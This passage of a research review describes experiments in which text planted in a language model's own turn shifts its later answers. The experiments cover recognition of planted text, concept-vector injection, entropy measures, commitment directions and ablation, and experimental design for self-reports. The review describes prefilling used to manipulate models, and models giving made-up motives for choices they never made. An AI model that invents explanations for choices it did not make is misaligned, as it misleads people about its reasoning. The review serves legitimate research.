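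The model's returns to its usual choice are easiest to explain by a stable disposition, which can operate whether or not the model recognises the planted text. A further test on Claude Opus 4.5 included questions on which its seven answers had disagreed. The more consistent the answers had been, the more often the model returned to its usual choice, but its recognition of the planted text hardly changed. Some of the difference in returns is expected, since a model with a weak preference would sometimes choose the other option anyway. The difference still fits the prediction that commitment effects are largest on questions that training left open, which the main experiment excluded.

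### Explaining a choice the model did not make

In 53% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference after an invented earlier turn, it did not acknowledge the planted answer. For example, after a planted reply favouring upbeat pop as background music, it simply chose lo-fi beats and gave its reasons. In 22% of cases, it explicitly corrected the planted answer.

Some of these corrections included an explanation of the planted answer. Claude Opus 4.5 normally picks a wildflower garden over a manicured lawn. After a planted reply choosing the lawn, it switched to the wildflowers and explained that its first answer "leaned toward what's conventionally valued". It then said it had written everything. The model had not chosen the lawn, so it was giving a motive for someone else's choice in what sounded like self-knowledge.

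People do something similar. In experiments on *choice blindness*, a researcher secretly swaps what someone chose for what they rejected and asks them to explain the choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an experiment with photographs of faces in which people noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. In Wu's own study, 50 people chose the better of two chatbot replies and noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. Many then justified the reply they had rejected. One person who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star then praised the accuracy of the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet.

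Wu also had fifteen language models compare pairs of replies and then calmly told each model that it had preferred the reply it had rejected. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. Wu left the models' own turns unchanged, so a model could find its real choice by rereading the conversation.

However, when the model's earlier turn contained only the label of its choice, without its reasons, acceptance of the user's version rose significantly in four models. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though the label still contradicted the user. A bare answer may therefore be easier to override than one with an explanation, which matters when a researcher decides how much text to plant.

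### What makes planted text recognisable

Some models that seldom recognised planted text did so more often when its style was strange enough. Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite the planted text in capitals, in pirate dialect and in cute internet slang full of stutters. Gemma 3 27B answered "not me" for 1% of the text in capitals but 96% of the text in slang. Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 accepted almost all of the rewritten text as their own, answering "not me" for at most 0.1% of the pirate text and less than 8% of the slang. Extreme styles may also lead a model to role-play, so these rates are only a rough guide to its sensitivity to style.

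Recognition also depends on how the researcher asks. With the standard question, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to chance (50%) at telling invented earlier turns from its own. When it could reason first, or when the question described the signs of planted text, its *balanced accuracy* (the average of its success rates on planted and genuine text) rose to about 70%. A model that rarely answers "not me" may therefore still have information about who wrote the text.

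Warning the model in advance is riskier, because it can change the behaviour that the researcher wants to measure. A system prompt warning about planted text made Claude Opus 4.5 return to its usual preference 17 to 45 percentage points more often, depending on where the text appeared. But the model also abandoned genuine earlier answers in 12% of conversations, compared with 1% without the warning.

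### Claiming a planted word

These experiments show which features of the text affect a "not me" answer, but not what happens inside the model. Lindsey (2026) investigated this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing models' internal activations. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and planted a random word, such as "bread", as their reply. Lindsey then asked whether they had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

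Lindsey then repeated the conversation while adding a *concept vector* for "bread" to the model's activations as it processed the sentence, before the planted word. A concept vector is the pattern of activation that a concept produces, compared with the average pattern for other concepts. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 often said it had meant to write the word and invented a reason why bread had come to mind. In one case, it gave a far-fetched connection between the sentence and bread, then backed away from it.

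The experiment used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and measured how often the model called the word accidental. Injecting the matching concept significantly reduced this rate in Claude Opus 4.1, but only at certain layers. The effect was strongest slightly past the halfway point of the network. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones.

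Three controls make the result more convincing. Lindsey injected a random concept instead of the matching one, to check that the change depended on the match with the planted word and not just on disturbing the network. Injecting the matching concept later, while the model processed the question about the planted word, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

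Lindsey's interpretation is that the model checks the planted word against an internal record of what it was about to say. A more modest interpretation is that the injection makes the sentence seem related to bread, so "bread" looks like a reasonable reply. The model would then be judging whether the word fits the conversation rather than remembering an intention. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities between consulting a stored intention and working out the answer again from the text, and the controls do not establish which is right.

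A related experiment leaves the same question open. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct open-ended requests and planted the start of its replies. After "Think of a food", for example, they planted the start of a reply about haggis. They told the model that there was a 50% chance of planted text and asked it to say at the end of its answer whether there was any. For the five topics on which short planted openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave the answer "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

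The researchers then replaced the stored intermediate results for the user's message with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the topics and to 0.16 for the other. The replacement worked even when they made it after the reply was complete, just before the model assessed it. When applied to replies with no planted text, it could produce a false alarm in all eight topics tested. The verdict therefore depended on comparing the reply with the model's internal representation of the request. That representation might contain a plan to discuss a particular food, or just a description of what the user asked for.

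Either way, these results suggest that a model may accept a planted self-description as its own if it fits the conversation. Random words are easy to reject, but a model may have no reason to reject "I am a cautious decision-maker" because chatbots commonly say such things.

### Entropy on a model's own text

A model can also respond differently to its own text without commenting on it. G. and Lindsey measured this with *entropy*, which describes how widely a model spreads its predictions for the next token:

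H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is measured in nats. It is 0.69 nats if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 nats if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. Lower entropy means a more certain prediction of the next token.

For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. Much of that difference could come from the chat format and the kind of writing, so the researchers also compared chatbots' replies to identical questions. There, the gap between a model's own replies and other models' grew steadily with model size, from roughly zero at two billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

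The researchers measured the gap at several stages of OLMo-3 32B's training, using versions its developers had released. The base model showed essentially no gap. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, entropy was lower on the model's own text than on other models' text when the text was in the assistant's turn, but higher when it was in the user's turn. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, the gap appeared wherever the text was placed. A final stage of reinforcement learning, on tasks whose answers a program can check, widened the gap.

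One cause seems to be *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the token that actually came next. A model's own text contains few surprises, because the program drew each token from the model's own predictions. In tests where the researchers added a single token to a fixed context, the change in entropy roughly followed

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

where S is the surprise of the added token, H is the entropy before it, and a and β are constants fitted to the data. With a positive, a token that is less surprising than expected lowers the entropy, and a more surprising one raises it. In a chat, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Outside the chat format, β was close to zero. The researchers also pushed the model's activations towards the pattern for high surprise, and its entropy rose.

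This mechanism does not require the model to identify itself as the author, and it appears to be separate from the one behind explicit verdicts. When G. and Lindsey transferred only the part of the haggis change that involved surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same. Transferring the remaining part reproduced the full effect. Researchers therefore can't assume that a planted statement works like a natural one just because the model answers "me".

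Planted text can also disturb what the model writes afterwards. The instruction-tuned Llama's entropy over roughly the next 300 tokens was higher when an opening about haggis followed the open request for a food than when it followed a request to describe haggis. This held for all eight topics. The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because the opening narrowed an otherwise open question.

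### Planted and natural statements compared

Planted statements may understate the effect of natural ones, for two reasons. The preference benchmark planted answers that the models consistently rejected when asked normally, so the planted text conflicted with a firm preference. A natural first answer to an open question conflicts less with the model's preferences, because the model was already fairly likely to give it. A model is also more certain of what comes next after its own words, which might make its later answers more uniform. But G. and Lindsey measured certainty about the next token of a text, not answers to later questions about the model, so the effect on later answers is a guess.

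Explicit recognition probably explains little of the difference in the benchmark's invented earlier turns. Claude Opus 4.5 kept the planted preference in 67% of all cases and in about 69% of those where it answered "me". When the planted text was in its reasoning, the figures were about 51% and 62%, so recognition might matter more there. Both comparisons are rough, because changing its preference may have led the model to answer "not me" in some cases.

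A planted statement can also exaggerate the effect. Claude Opus 4.5's normal reply to the garden question was "Wildflower garden", but the planted reply was five sentences praising lawns. Those arguments might have influenced the model regardless of who wrote them, as the essays about Putin apparently did. The benchmark didn't test the same text presented as the user's opinion, so it can't show how much of the effect depended on the model appearing to have written it.

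Comparisons between models are especially risky. If a planted self-description changes Gemma's later answers more than Claude's, Gemma may be more easily influenced by its own statements, or Claude may be more sensitive to text it did not write. Matching the planted text to the model's own style reduces this problem. When Wang and colleagues included five of Claude Opus 4.5's genuine replies as examples in the instructions for writing the planted text, the model's recognition of it fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for openings, and from 9% to zero for earlier turns. The model also returned to its usual preference less often, though this change was smaller. Armstrong planted a single Yes or No, which avoids most of the style problem, but the planted answer can still be one the model would rarely have given.

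## Measurements inside the model

If two conversations differ only in a single planted word, every later difference in the model's calculations comes from that word, so a researcher can follow the effect of an answer through the network. Armstrong did this in 19 instruction-tuned models and three base models, all open-weight (anyone can download their weights), with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters.

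The questions were about 120 things, 30 in each of four categories: activities, foods, animals and social groups such as nurses or politicians. Each category had six yes-or-no questions that applied to all its members. For chess, for example, they included whether it is a sport, whether it is dangerous and whether it is mainly a hobby. Asking any two of the six in either order gives 30 ordered pairs for each thing, or 3,600 in total. In the main version, a system prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The model then received one question, a Yes or No planted in its own turn, and the other question.

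### Coupling

Armstrong measured the *coupling* of two questions, which is the shift in the log-odds of the second answer when the first is switched from No to Yes:

κ = ℓ(second answer, after Yes) − ℓ(second answer, after No)

Here ℓ is the log-odds of a Yes, ln(P(Yes)/P(No)). Suppose a model answers Yes to "Is chess mainly a hobby?" 25% of the time after a planted Yes to "Is chess a sport?" and 50% after a planted No. The log-odds are −1.10 and 0, so the coupling is −1.10. A positive coupling would mean that a Yes to the first question made a Yes to the second more likely.

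A small change in probability near certainty produces a large change in log-odds. If the probability of Yes rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, the coupling is 2.30, twice the size of the shift in the chess example, but a user would almost never see a different answer. This matters because, in about two thirds of the pairs, the instruction-tuned models gave one answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when asked it alone. Switching the first answer changed the probability of a Yes to the second by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 18 of these 19 models, and by an average of 71 points in the other, Qwen3-0.6B.

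Kang had the same problem with one of these models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, whose answers were nearly certain for 17 of 18 question pairs. Kang argues that researchers should check how spread out a model's answer probabilities are before treating them like the responses of a human population.

### The commitment direction

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each token it processes. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it to the numbers already there, and the final version determines the prediction for the next token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference between two lists as a direction in that space.

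Armstrong recorded the list at the planted answer, once for Yes and once for No, and subtracted one from the other. The result is the question's *commitment direction*:

d = h(Yes) − h(No)

At the network's input, this difference is the same for every question because it reflects only the two words. In later layers, it also depends on which question the word answers. A Yes to "Are most lawyers honest?" might then have a similar effect to a Yes to "Are most lawyers trustworthy?", but a different effect from a Yes to "Are most lawyers overpaid?"

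If these traces matter, two questions with similar directions should have a more positive coupling. Armstrong found this in all 22 models, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85. Larger models generally had higher correlations. Each direction came from a conversation containing only one question, so the other question could not have influenced it. A correlation of 0.27 to 0.68 remained after adjusting for how similar the two questions were in wording and in the model's internal state just before it answered. Networks with random weights mostly had correlations near zero.

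Armstrong chose the layer for this comparison using half of the things and tested it on the other half. However, the same six questions per group appeared in both halves, so the result is less certain to hold for new questions.

### Removing the direction

The correlation doesn't show that a model uses these directions when it answers. To test this, Armstrong averaged the directions of many questions into one *shared direction* for each model and removed it, a procedure called *ablation*. At each token, in the layers where later parts of the text pick up the earlier answer, Armstrong measured how far the model's state lay along the shared direction and reset that amount to its average in ordinary text. The rest of the state stayed the same. (Yang and Jia had pushed models along a comparable direction to make them retract answers.)

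The ablation left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. Removing a random direction instead left 75% to 106% of it in the instruction-tuned models, so the result was not due to general damage.

It is less clear what the shared direction represents. It is an average over chess, tomatoes and politicians, so most topic-specific content should have cancelled out, perhaps leaving little more than the fact that the answer was Yes. Armstrong also removed this direction from the tokens of the second question. The ablation could therefore have reduced the coupling by changing how the model answers yes-or-no questions in general.

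The side effects suggest that this happened in some models. After the ablation, Qwen3-0.6B kept only 30% of its usual answers to questions asked with no earlier answer in the conversation. Gemma-2-27B became 15 times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, and lost 23 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Most of the damage to text prediction came from changing the first token of the text, which receives a large share of attention in many models, whatever that token is. When Armstrong left that token unchanged, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B. The ablation still removed nearly all of the coupling. Sixteen models now kept at least 90% of their answers to single questions, but Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 78%, Qwen3-4B 66% and Qwen3-1.7B 60%.

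Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no. In the three models that changed many of their answers, the loss of coupling is poor evidence of a separate mechanism for earlier answers. It is better evidence in the other sixteen, although their log-odds on single questions often shifted too.

### Positive and negative coupling

Plain copying can't explain the results for 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, where most couplings were negative. Some couplings should be negative because the questions conflict. A food that is a fruit is usually not also a vegetable, a dangerous animal is rarely a good pet, and people who consider bankers overpaid may be less inclined to trust them. On a rough count, about a fifth to a third of the 60 combinations of questions conflict in this way. But coupling was negative for 88% of the pairs in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507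 and 81% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many of these must be pairs where a Yes to one question is no reason to answer No to the other, although some of the shifts may have been too small to change an answer.

Qwen3-0.6B had the opposite problem, with positive coupling in 100% of pairs. Planting a Yes to whether a tomato is a fruit made the model more likely to say it is also a vegetable, as it would if it were simply copying the earlier Yes.

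Instruction tuning made positive coupling less common. The share of pairs with positive coupling fell from 93% in the base version to 48% in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, from 74% to 52% in Qwen3-4B and from 63% to 44% in Qwen2.5-7B. To see why, Armstrong took conversations with a planted No and added a fixed amount of the shared direction to the model's state, which moved it towards the state it would have had after a Yes. This made a Yes to the second question less likely for 0% to 21% of questions in the three base models, for 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions and for 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same base as Qwen3-4B.

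This response to the added direction predicted a pair's coupling fairly well in most models, but the strength of the first answer's trace along that direction barely predicted it. The models therefore seem to differ mainly in how they use that trace when answering the next question.

Armstrong also looked for the attention heads that pass on the answer. In the base models and the smallest instruction-tuned ones, the ten most important heads could reproduce the whole coupling. In models with 70 billion parameters or more, ten heads reproduced only 28% to 40% of it. Heads that reproduce the whole coupling aren't necessarily copying the answer, since ten heads also did so in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where only 18% of the pairs had positive coupling.

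### A change of system prompt

Armstrong tested six models with two other formats. One kept the survey prompt but replaced the questions with statements to mark True or False. The other replaced the survey prompt with an instruction to answer as a helpful assistant.

| Model | Positive pairs, survey | Positive pairs, true or false | Positive pairs, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 18% | 81% |
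| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44% | 46% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19% | 26% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 35% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47% | 47% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48% | 33% | 46% |

In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a planted Yes had the opposite of its usual effect under the assistant prompt, even though the questions and planted answers were the same as under the survey prompt. The ten heads that had carried the coupling under the survey prompt now pushed the second answer the opposite way. The similarity of the commitment directions still predicted which pairs had the more positive coupling. In each of the other five models, the heads that carried the coupling pushed the second answer in the same direction under both prompts.

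Kang's results for this model also depend on the prompt. When the model answered directly, its answers to one pair of survey questions disagreed about equally often in either order. When it played a survey respondent, they almost always disagreed in one order and almost never in the other.

Nobody has established why the reversal happens. A model playing a member of the public may predict a mixture of opinions, so that one Yes makes the next less likely, whereas it may not do so when answering as an assistant. But most of the other models changed much less with the same survey prompt.

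"Commitment" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what Armstrong measured, because it suggests that the model keeps to its answer, as Gemma did with its choice of latitude. Armstrong's model goes on to answer a different question, and its second answer may support the first, contradict it or have little to do with it. A negative coupling is still a commitment effect, but it is evidence of hardening only if a Yes to the first question is a reason to say No to the second. It is also unclear whether the first answer has to be the model's own, because Armstrong did not test whether the same Yes or No in the user's turn would leave a similar trace.

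Averaging over many pairs of self-reports could hide a strong effect if positive and negative couplings cancel out. An effect found under one system prompt could also reverse under another.

### Masking and replacing earlier replies

Researchers can also hide or replace the earlier statements. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied maths problems that a user reveals gradually. In one example, the user first asks how many laps Ben has finished, and only later says that he planned to swim 30 laps a day for ten days but had to stop after three. Models often guess before they have all the facts. Lin and colleagues call it *self-anchored drift* when these early guesses pull the final answer away from the facts.

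Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of the problems when it received the original text, 87.4% when it received the pieces in their new order in a single message, and 65.9% when it received them one at a time and replied to each. Reordering the facts therefore explains little of the drop.

In 537 conversations, the researchers masked the passages in which the model had committed to a wrong answer, then measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. In 324 conversations, the wrong answer had been at least as probable as the right one before masking, and masking raised this difference by an average of 0.861. In the other 213, where the right answer was already more probable, the average change was 0.005.

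Selection could explain some of this contrast, because almost any change to the text might help the cases that started out worst. But selection should also have hurt the cases that started out best, and those stayed the same. The average improvement over all 537 conversations was about 0.52.

In a simpler test, the researchers replaced each of the model's earlier replies with acknowledgements such as "Received" and "Noted", and left the user's messages unchanged. The model then solved 80.6% of the problems, which closed about two thirds of the gap between receiving the pieces in separate messages and receiving them in one. The acknowledgements were as long as the original replies, so the length of the conversation can't explain the improvement.

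Huang and colleagues found a similar result in ordinary chats. They took 96 replies in which GPT-5.2 appeared to have wrongly carried over a fact, a piece of code or an assumption from an earlier reply. When they replaced its earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers, none of the new answers had the problem. This was partly guaranteed, because an error can't carry over from text that is no longer there. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as if it had written it.

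Lin and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B complete problems followed by a planted turn in which the model claimed to have checked a wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%. When the wrong answer appeared as a hint in the user's message, accuracy fell only to 63.1%. The researchers warn against attributing this difference to the model treating the planted answer as its own, because the two versions also differed in wording and layout. For example, after the planted turn, the user just asked for the final answer, which may have made the model more likely to repeat the wrong one.

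Further training greatly reduced the problem. The researchers trained the model so that its final answer after a gradual conversation matched what an unmodified copy would say when given the whole problem at once. It then solved 82.5% of the gradual problems and 89.3% of those with a planted wrong solution. The model could still use its own earlier turns, since its accuracy was also 82.5% when a problem required a number it had made up earlier in the conversation.

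Asking each model to restate its goal before every reply raised the original model's accuracy from 65.9% to 72.8% but lowered the trained model's from 82.5% to 79.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that mistaken summaries may become new anchors for later replies.

The acknowledgement test would also be useful for personality questionnaires, because replacing only the answers would separate their effect from the effect of the earlier questions.

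### What a self-report version would have to measure

Armstrong's one-word survey answers were not about the model, and the models could not reason before replying. To study self-reports, researchers could insert a Yes or No after "Are you a cautious decision-maker?" and then ask about a coin toss, tidiness or a preference for prose. They would need to decide beforehand which answers fit together, preferably using ratings from people who had not seen the results. Otherwise, they could not tell a coherent negative coupling from an arbitrary one.

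The questions would also need to be ones that the model sometimes answers Yes and sometimes No in fresh sessions, since shifts are hard to see when the model is already nearly certain. The cautious answer should be Yes for some questions about caution and No for others, to make copying detectable.

Measuring a model's internal state during a self-report is also problematic because the question changes that state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses *deferred commitment* for the error of treating a model's report of a choice as evidence that it had made the choice before anyone asked.

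To measure the effect of asking a model about its state, Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were at each turn of 100 conversations. They also trained a probe for each of the four states and read it during the model's previous reply and again at the start of its answer to the rating question. Where the probe readings and ratings were clearly related, the earlier reading explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and the later one explained 13.6%.

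Asking for a rating moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued without the request. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. This shift does not confound Armstrong's measurement of the effect of an answer, because both conversations contain the same question. But to learn what state the model was in before it described itself, a researcher would have to take the reading before asking.

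The measurement must also be specific to the trait. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the models' activations along a probe's direction, the ratings usually moved as expected, so the models seem to use the information the probe picks up. But a rating was most strongly related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. The models' self-ratings were also related almost as closely to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant". A self-report study would therefore need to check whether a model's early claim to be cautious changes only its later answers about its own caution, or also its answers about other traits and about the user's caution.

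The same applies to experiments that inject a concept into a model's activations. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) includes a control for these experiments in which the model judges someone else's writing under the same injection.

Finally, researchers could remove the shared direction found with questions about chess and tomatoes, and check whether this eliminates the coupling between self-reports without changing those the model gives in fresh sessions. If it does, self-descriptions probably influence later answers through the same general trace as any other Yes or No answer. If the coupling remains, self-descriptions must leave another trace that the factual questions did not reveal.

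## How to separate commitment from stable self-knowledge

Suppose two models, P and Q, each answer 20 yes-or-no questions about caution in one conversation, and Yes is always the cautious answer. Model P says Yes to every question in every conversation. Model Q picks its first answer at random, with equal odds of Yes and No, and then repeats it for the other 19 questions. Both models' answers are 100% consistent within each conversation.

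A longer questionnaire wouldn't help, because 500 matching answers from Q would still reflect a single coin toss. Standard statistics can even favour Q. Psychologists often use Cronbach's alpha to check whether the items on a questionnaire measure the same trait. Q would get a perfect score of 1 over many conversations, while P would get no score because its answers never vary.

A researcher can tell P from Q by comparing answers across fresh sessions. Two sessions with P always match, so P scores 100%. Two sessions with Q match only when both coins land the same way, which happens half the time, so Q scores 50%. The researcher can also fill in the first answer as No. Q then says No to the other 19 questions, while P still says Yes.

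A researcher needs both tests. Suppose Q's coin gives Yes 90% of the time. Answers from two fresh sessions then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so Q could look like a slightly noisy version of P. But a planted No would still turn all of Q's later answers to No.

### Building the experiment

Most of the following conditions come from published experiments on facts, preferences or maths problems.

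The researcher first measures a *fresh-session baseline* by asking the later question on its own many times, each in a new session. The temperature should not be 0, because a model that is 51% likely to say Yes would then say Yes every time, which would make its answer look stable. The wording of the question should also vary. The most useful questions have a Yes rate between roughly 0.2 and 0.8.

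Next, the researcher adds an opening question, such as "Are you a cautious decision-maker?", and plants a Yes in half of the conversations and a No in the other half. Models sometimes recognise planted text, as Wang and colleagues found, but open questions offer a way round this. If the model answers both Yes and No in fresh sessions, the researcher can plant its own genuine replies. A transcript that contains a genuine reply to the same question is identical to one that arose naturally. (With a reasoning model, the researcher also has to keep or drop the written reasoning just as the product would.)

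The third step is the attribution swap. When Kumaran and colleagues credited a factual answer to another model, the answer was still about the same city. Swapping the attribution of a self-report such as "I am a cautious decision-maker" changes both who made the statement and whom it describes. To separate these effects, a further condition can have the user say "You are a cautious decision-maker", which describes the model but doesn't come from it. If this statement moves later answers as much as the model's own statement does, authorship matters little.

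Replacing the earlier exchange with neutral filler of equal length shows how any earlier exchange would affect the later self-report. The model's turn might contain two sentences about the history of the pencil instead of two about caution. A second version should keep the opening question and replace only the reply with "Noted", to separate the effect of the question from that of the reply.

The researcher should also ask the questions in reverse order, with the coin toss first and caution second. A model may answer a question differently only because it comes later in a conversation, and without the reversal that difference looks like an effect of the earlier answer.

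Finally, the later question should differ from the opening one in wording and content, so that the model isn't just repeating an answer. Good choices are a gamble, a question where "no" is the cautious answer, and a question about an unrelated trait such as tidiness.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures, with 200 trials in each condition. The later question is whether the model would take the certain $50 over the coin toss, so Yes is the cautious answer. In sessions with no earlier exchange, the model answers Yes 70% of the time. The table shows its Yes rates after a planted statement.

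| Planted statement | Presented as the model's own | Presented as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I am cautious" | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| "No, I am not cautious" | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Difference | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The commitment effect is 0.45. When the words come from another model, the effect is still 0.10, so that much could come from reading about caution in any form. The other 0.35 is due to the words being the model's own.

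To see how precise this figure is, the researcher adds up the sampling variance of the four rates, each of which is p(1 − p)/200:

standard error = √[(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 200] ≈ 0.063

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.35, from about 0.23 to 0.47. With only 20 trials per condition, it would extend 0.39 either side and include zero. Both intervals assume independent trials. If the 200 trials consist of ten repeats of 20 different gambles, the interval applies only to those 20 gambles. To generalise to others, the researcher should calculate the ownership effect for each gamble and see how much the 20 effects vary.

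From a baseline of 0.70, the model's own Yes raised the rate by 0.15 and its own No lowered it by 0.30. Character inference predicts a larger effect for No, because a No is more surprising from a model that leans towards caution. In the two-character calculation, with the starting odds adjusted to give a baseline of 0.70, one Yes raises the rate to 0.77 and one No lowers it to 0.53.

With a commitment effect of 0.45, a planted answer can make the model's later answers more or less consistent, depending on which answer is planted. If the researcher runs the conversation twice with the same planted Yes, the two later answers match 74.5% of the time, compared with 58% at baseline. With a planted No, they match 52% of the time, because the No pulls the model away from its usual lean toward Yes.

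The effect in ordinary use also depends on how often the model gives each opening answer. If it calls itself cautious in 90% of fresh sessions, its overall Yes rate on the gamble after answering the opening question is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.40, or about 0.81. That is 0.11 above the baseline, much less than the 0.45 difference between the two planted answers.

### Reading the results

Other patterns of results would point to other explanations.

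| Effect of the model's own statement | Effect of the same words from another model | Answers in fresh sessions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Agree | A stable disposition or a trained claim, as in model P |
| Small | Small | Vary | Answers vary at random, with no commitment |
| Large | Small | Vary | A commitment effect that depends on ownership |
| Large | Equally large | Vary | Copying, or the influence of any text about caution |
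| Large | Small | Agree | A stable default that the model's own statement can override |

The last row is easy to miss because a researcher who runs only fresh sessions would classify the model as P. The two middle rows with large effects could both describe Q, because a model that picks an answer by coin toss and then repeats it may or may not be affected by who gave the answer.

The remaining conditions narrow the explanation further. If the neutral filler alone raised the Yes rate from 0.70 to 0.83, most of the rise to 0.85 would have nothing to do with the model calling itself cautious. If a planted Yes produced more Yes answers even where No was the cautious reply, copying would be the best explanation. If it also changed answers about tidiness, coherence alone would not explain the effect.

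An effect that appears in only one question order needs careful interpretation. The asymmetry may be reasonable, since calling itself cautious might constrain how a model responds to a gamble, while refusing one gamble is weak evidence of its general character. It could also appear because the model was already certain of one of the answers.

### Question order and near-certain answers

Kang studied both problems in July 2026, using pairs of survey and judgement questions. The study started from the QQ equality, a regularity in human surveys. Question order changes how many people say Yes to each question, but the share who give different answers to the two questions stays nearly the same in both orders. In the Clinton and Gore poll, that share was about 22% in either order. The equality holds approximately across 72 datasets, and it follows from a model of judgement that uses the mathematics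 of quantum theory.

It is tempting to treat the equality as a sign of sophisticated judgement, but Kang proved that simple repetition satisfies it exactly. Suppose a and b are the Yes rates for two questions asked alone. A respondent repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question afresh. The probability of two different answers is then

(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

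Swapping a and b leaves this unchanged, so the order makes no difference. A version of model Q would therefore pass the test, even though its first answer strongly influences its second. Failing the test is not informative either, unless the researcher can find out why. A model could fail because it repeats Yes more readily than No, or because it repeats its first answer more in one order than in the other.

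In the experiment, Kang put each possible first answer in Qwen3-4B's own turn and read the probabilities of the second answer. Weighting these probabilities by how likely the model was to give each first answer shows what would happen in an ordinary conversation, as in the calculation that gave 0.81 above. The method also works for first answers that the model almost never gives by itself.

Agreement between a model's answers within a conversation is poor evidence of stable self-knowledge, because the answers can agree and still depend on the order of the questions. For one pair of questions, the model's two answers essentially never differed, whichever question came first. But it said Yes to both 39% of the time in one order and No to both every time in the other. Most of this shift came from one of the two ways of assigning the labels A and B to the answers.

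Thirteen pairs used A and B as labels, and swapping the labels changed whether four of these pairs satisfied the equality. In another pair, the difference between the two orders was −0.56 with one label assignment and +0.92 with the other. The average, +0.18, is far from both, so researchers should report the result for each assignment as well as the average.

The model's near-certain answers were the other problem. Kang called a pair *saturated* if more than half of its measured answers had a probability above 99%, and seven of eight pairs were still saturated when the model was asked to play a survey respondent. The measurements were sound, since probabilities and sampled answers agreed in every spot check, but they contained little information about how one answer shifts another because the model either kept an answer or flipped it completely.

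Averaging over many wordings can hide saturation. A baseline of 0.70 could mean that the model is unsure about every version of the question, or that it always says Yes to seven of ten wordings and No to the other three. In the second case, a planted statement would flip the model's answer on some wordings and have no effect on the rest. Researchers should check the rate for each wording before treating 0.70 as a degree of uncertainty. Kang tested one small model, so other models may be less saturated.

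### Stable answers without self-knowledge

A model that passes all these tests has stable self-reports, but they may still reveal little about it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, offer a good measure of stability. They adapted 52 questions from a list of website security questions, such as "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?", and asked 18 models each question ten times in independent sessions. They then scored the answers with Simpson's index:

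S = Σ p²

Here p is the share of the ten answers that gave a particular reply, and the sum runs over all the different replies. If a model answers vanilla seven times, pistachio twice and mint once, S is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.54. The index is slightly too high because it counts each answer as matching itself. Ten different answers would score 0.1, and model Q would score 0.55 on average. Counting only pairs of answers from different sessions fixes this. The ice cream example then has 44 matches in 90 pairs, or 0.49.

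Models with higher overall scores on the benchmark tended to have less stable answers, even though stability counted towards the overall score. Li and colleagues conclude that current training does little to give models a stable self-image. Another explanation may be that better models give more varied answers to questions that have no right answer. Either way, stability is only part of what a researcher wants to know. If a model is asked ten times for its favourite ice cream and always answers vanilla, its reports are consistent, but it never eats ice cream, so none of its behaviour can confirm the preference.

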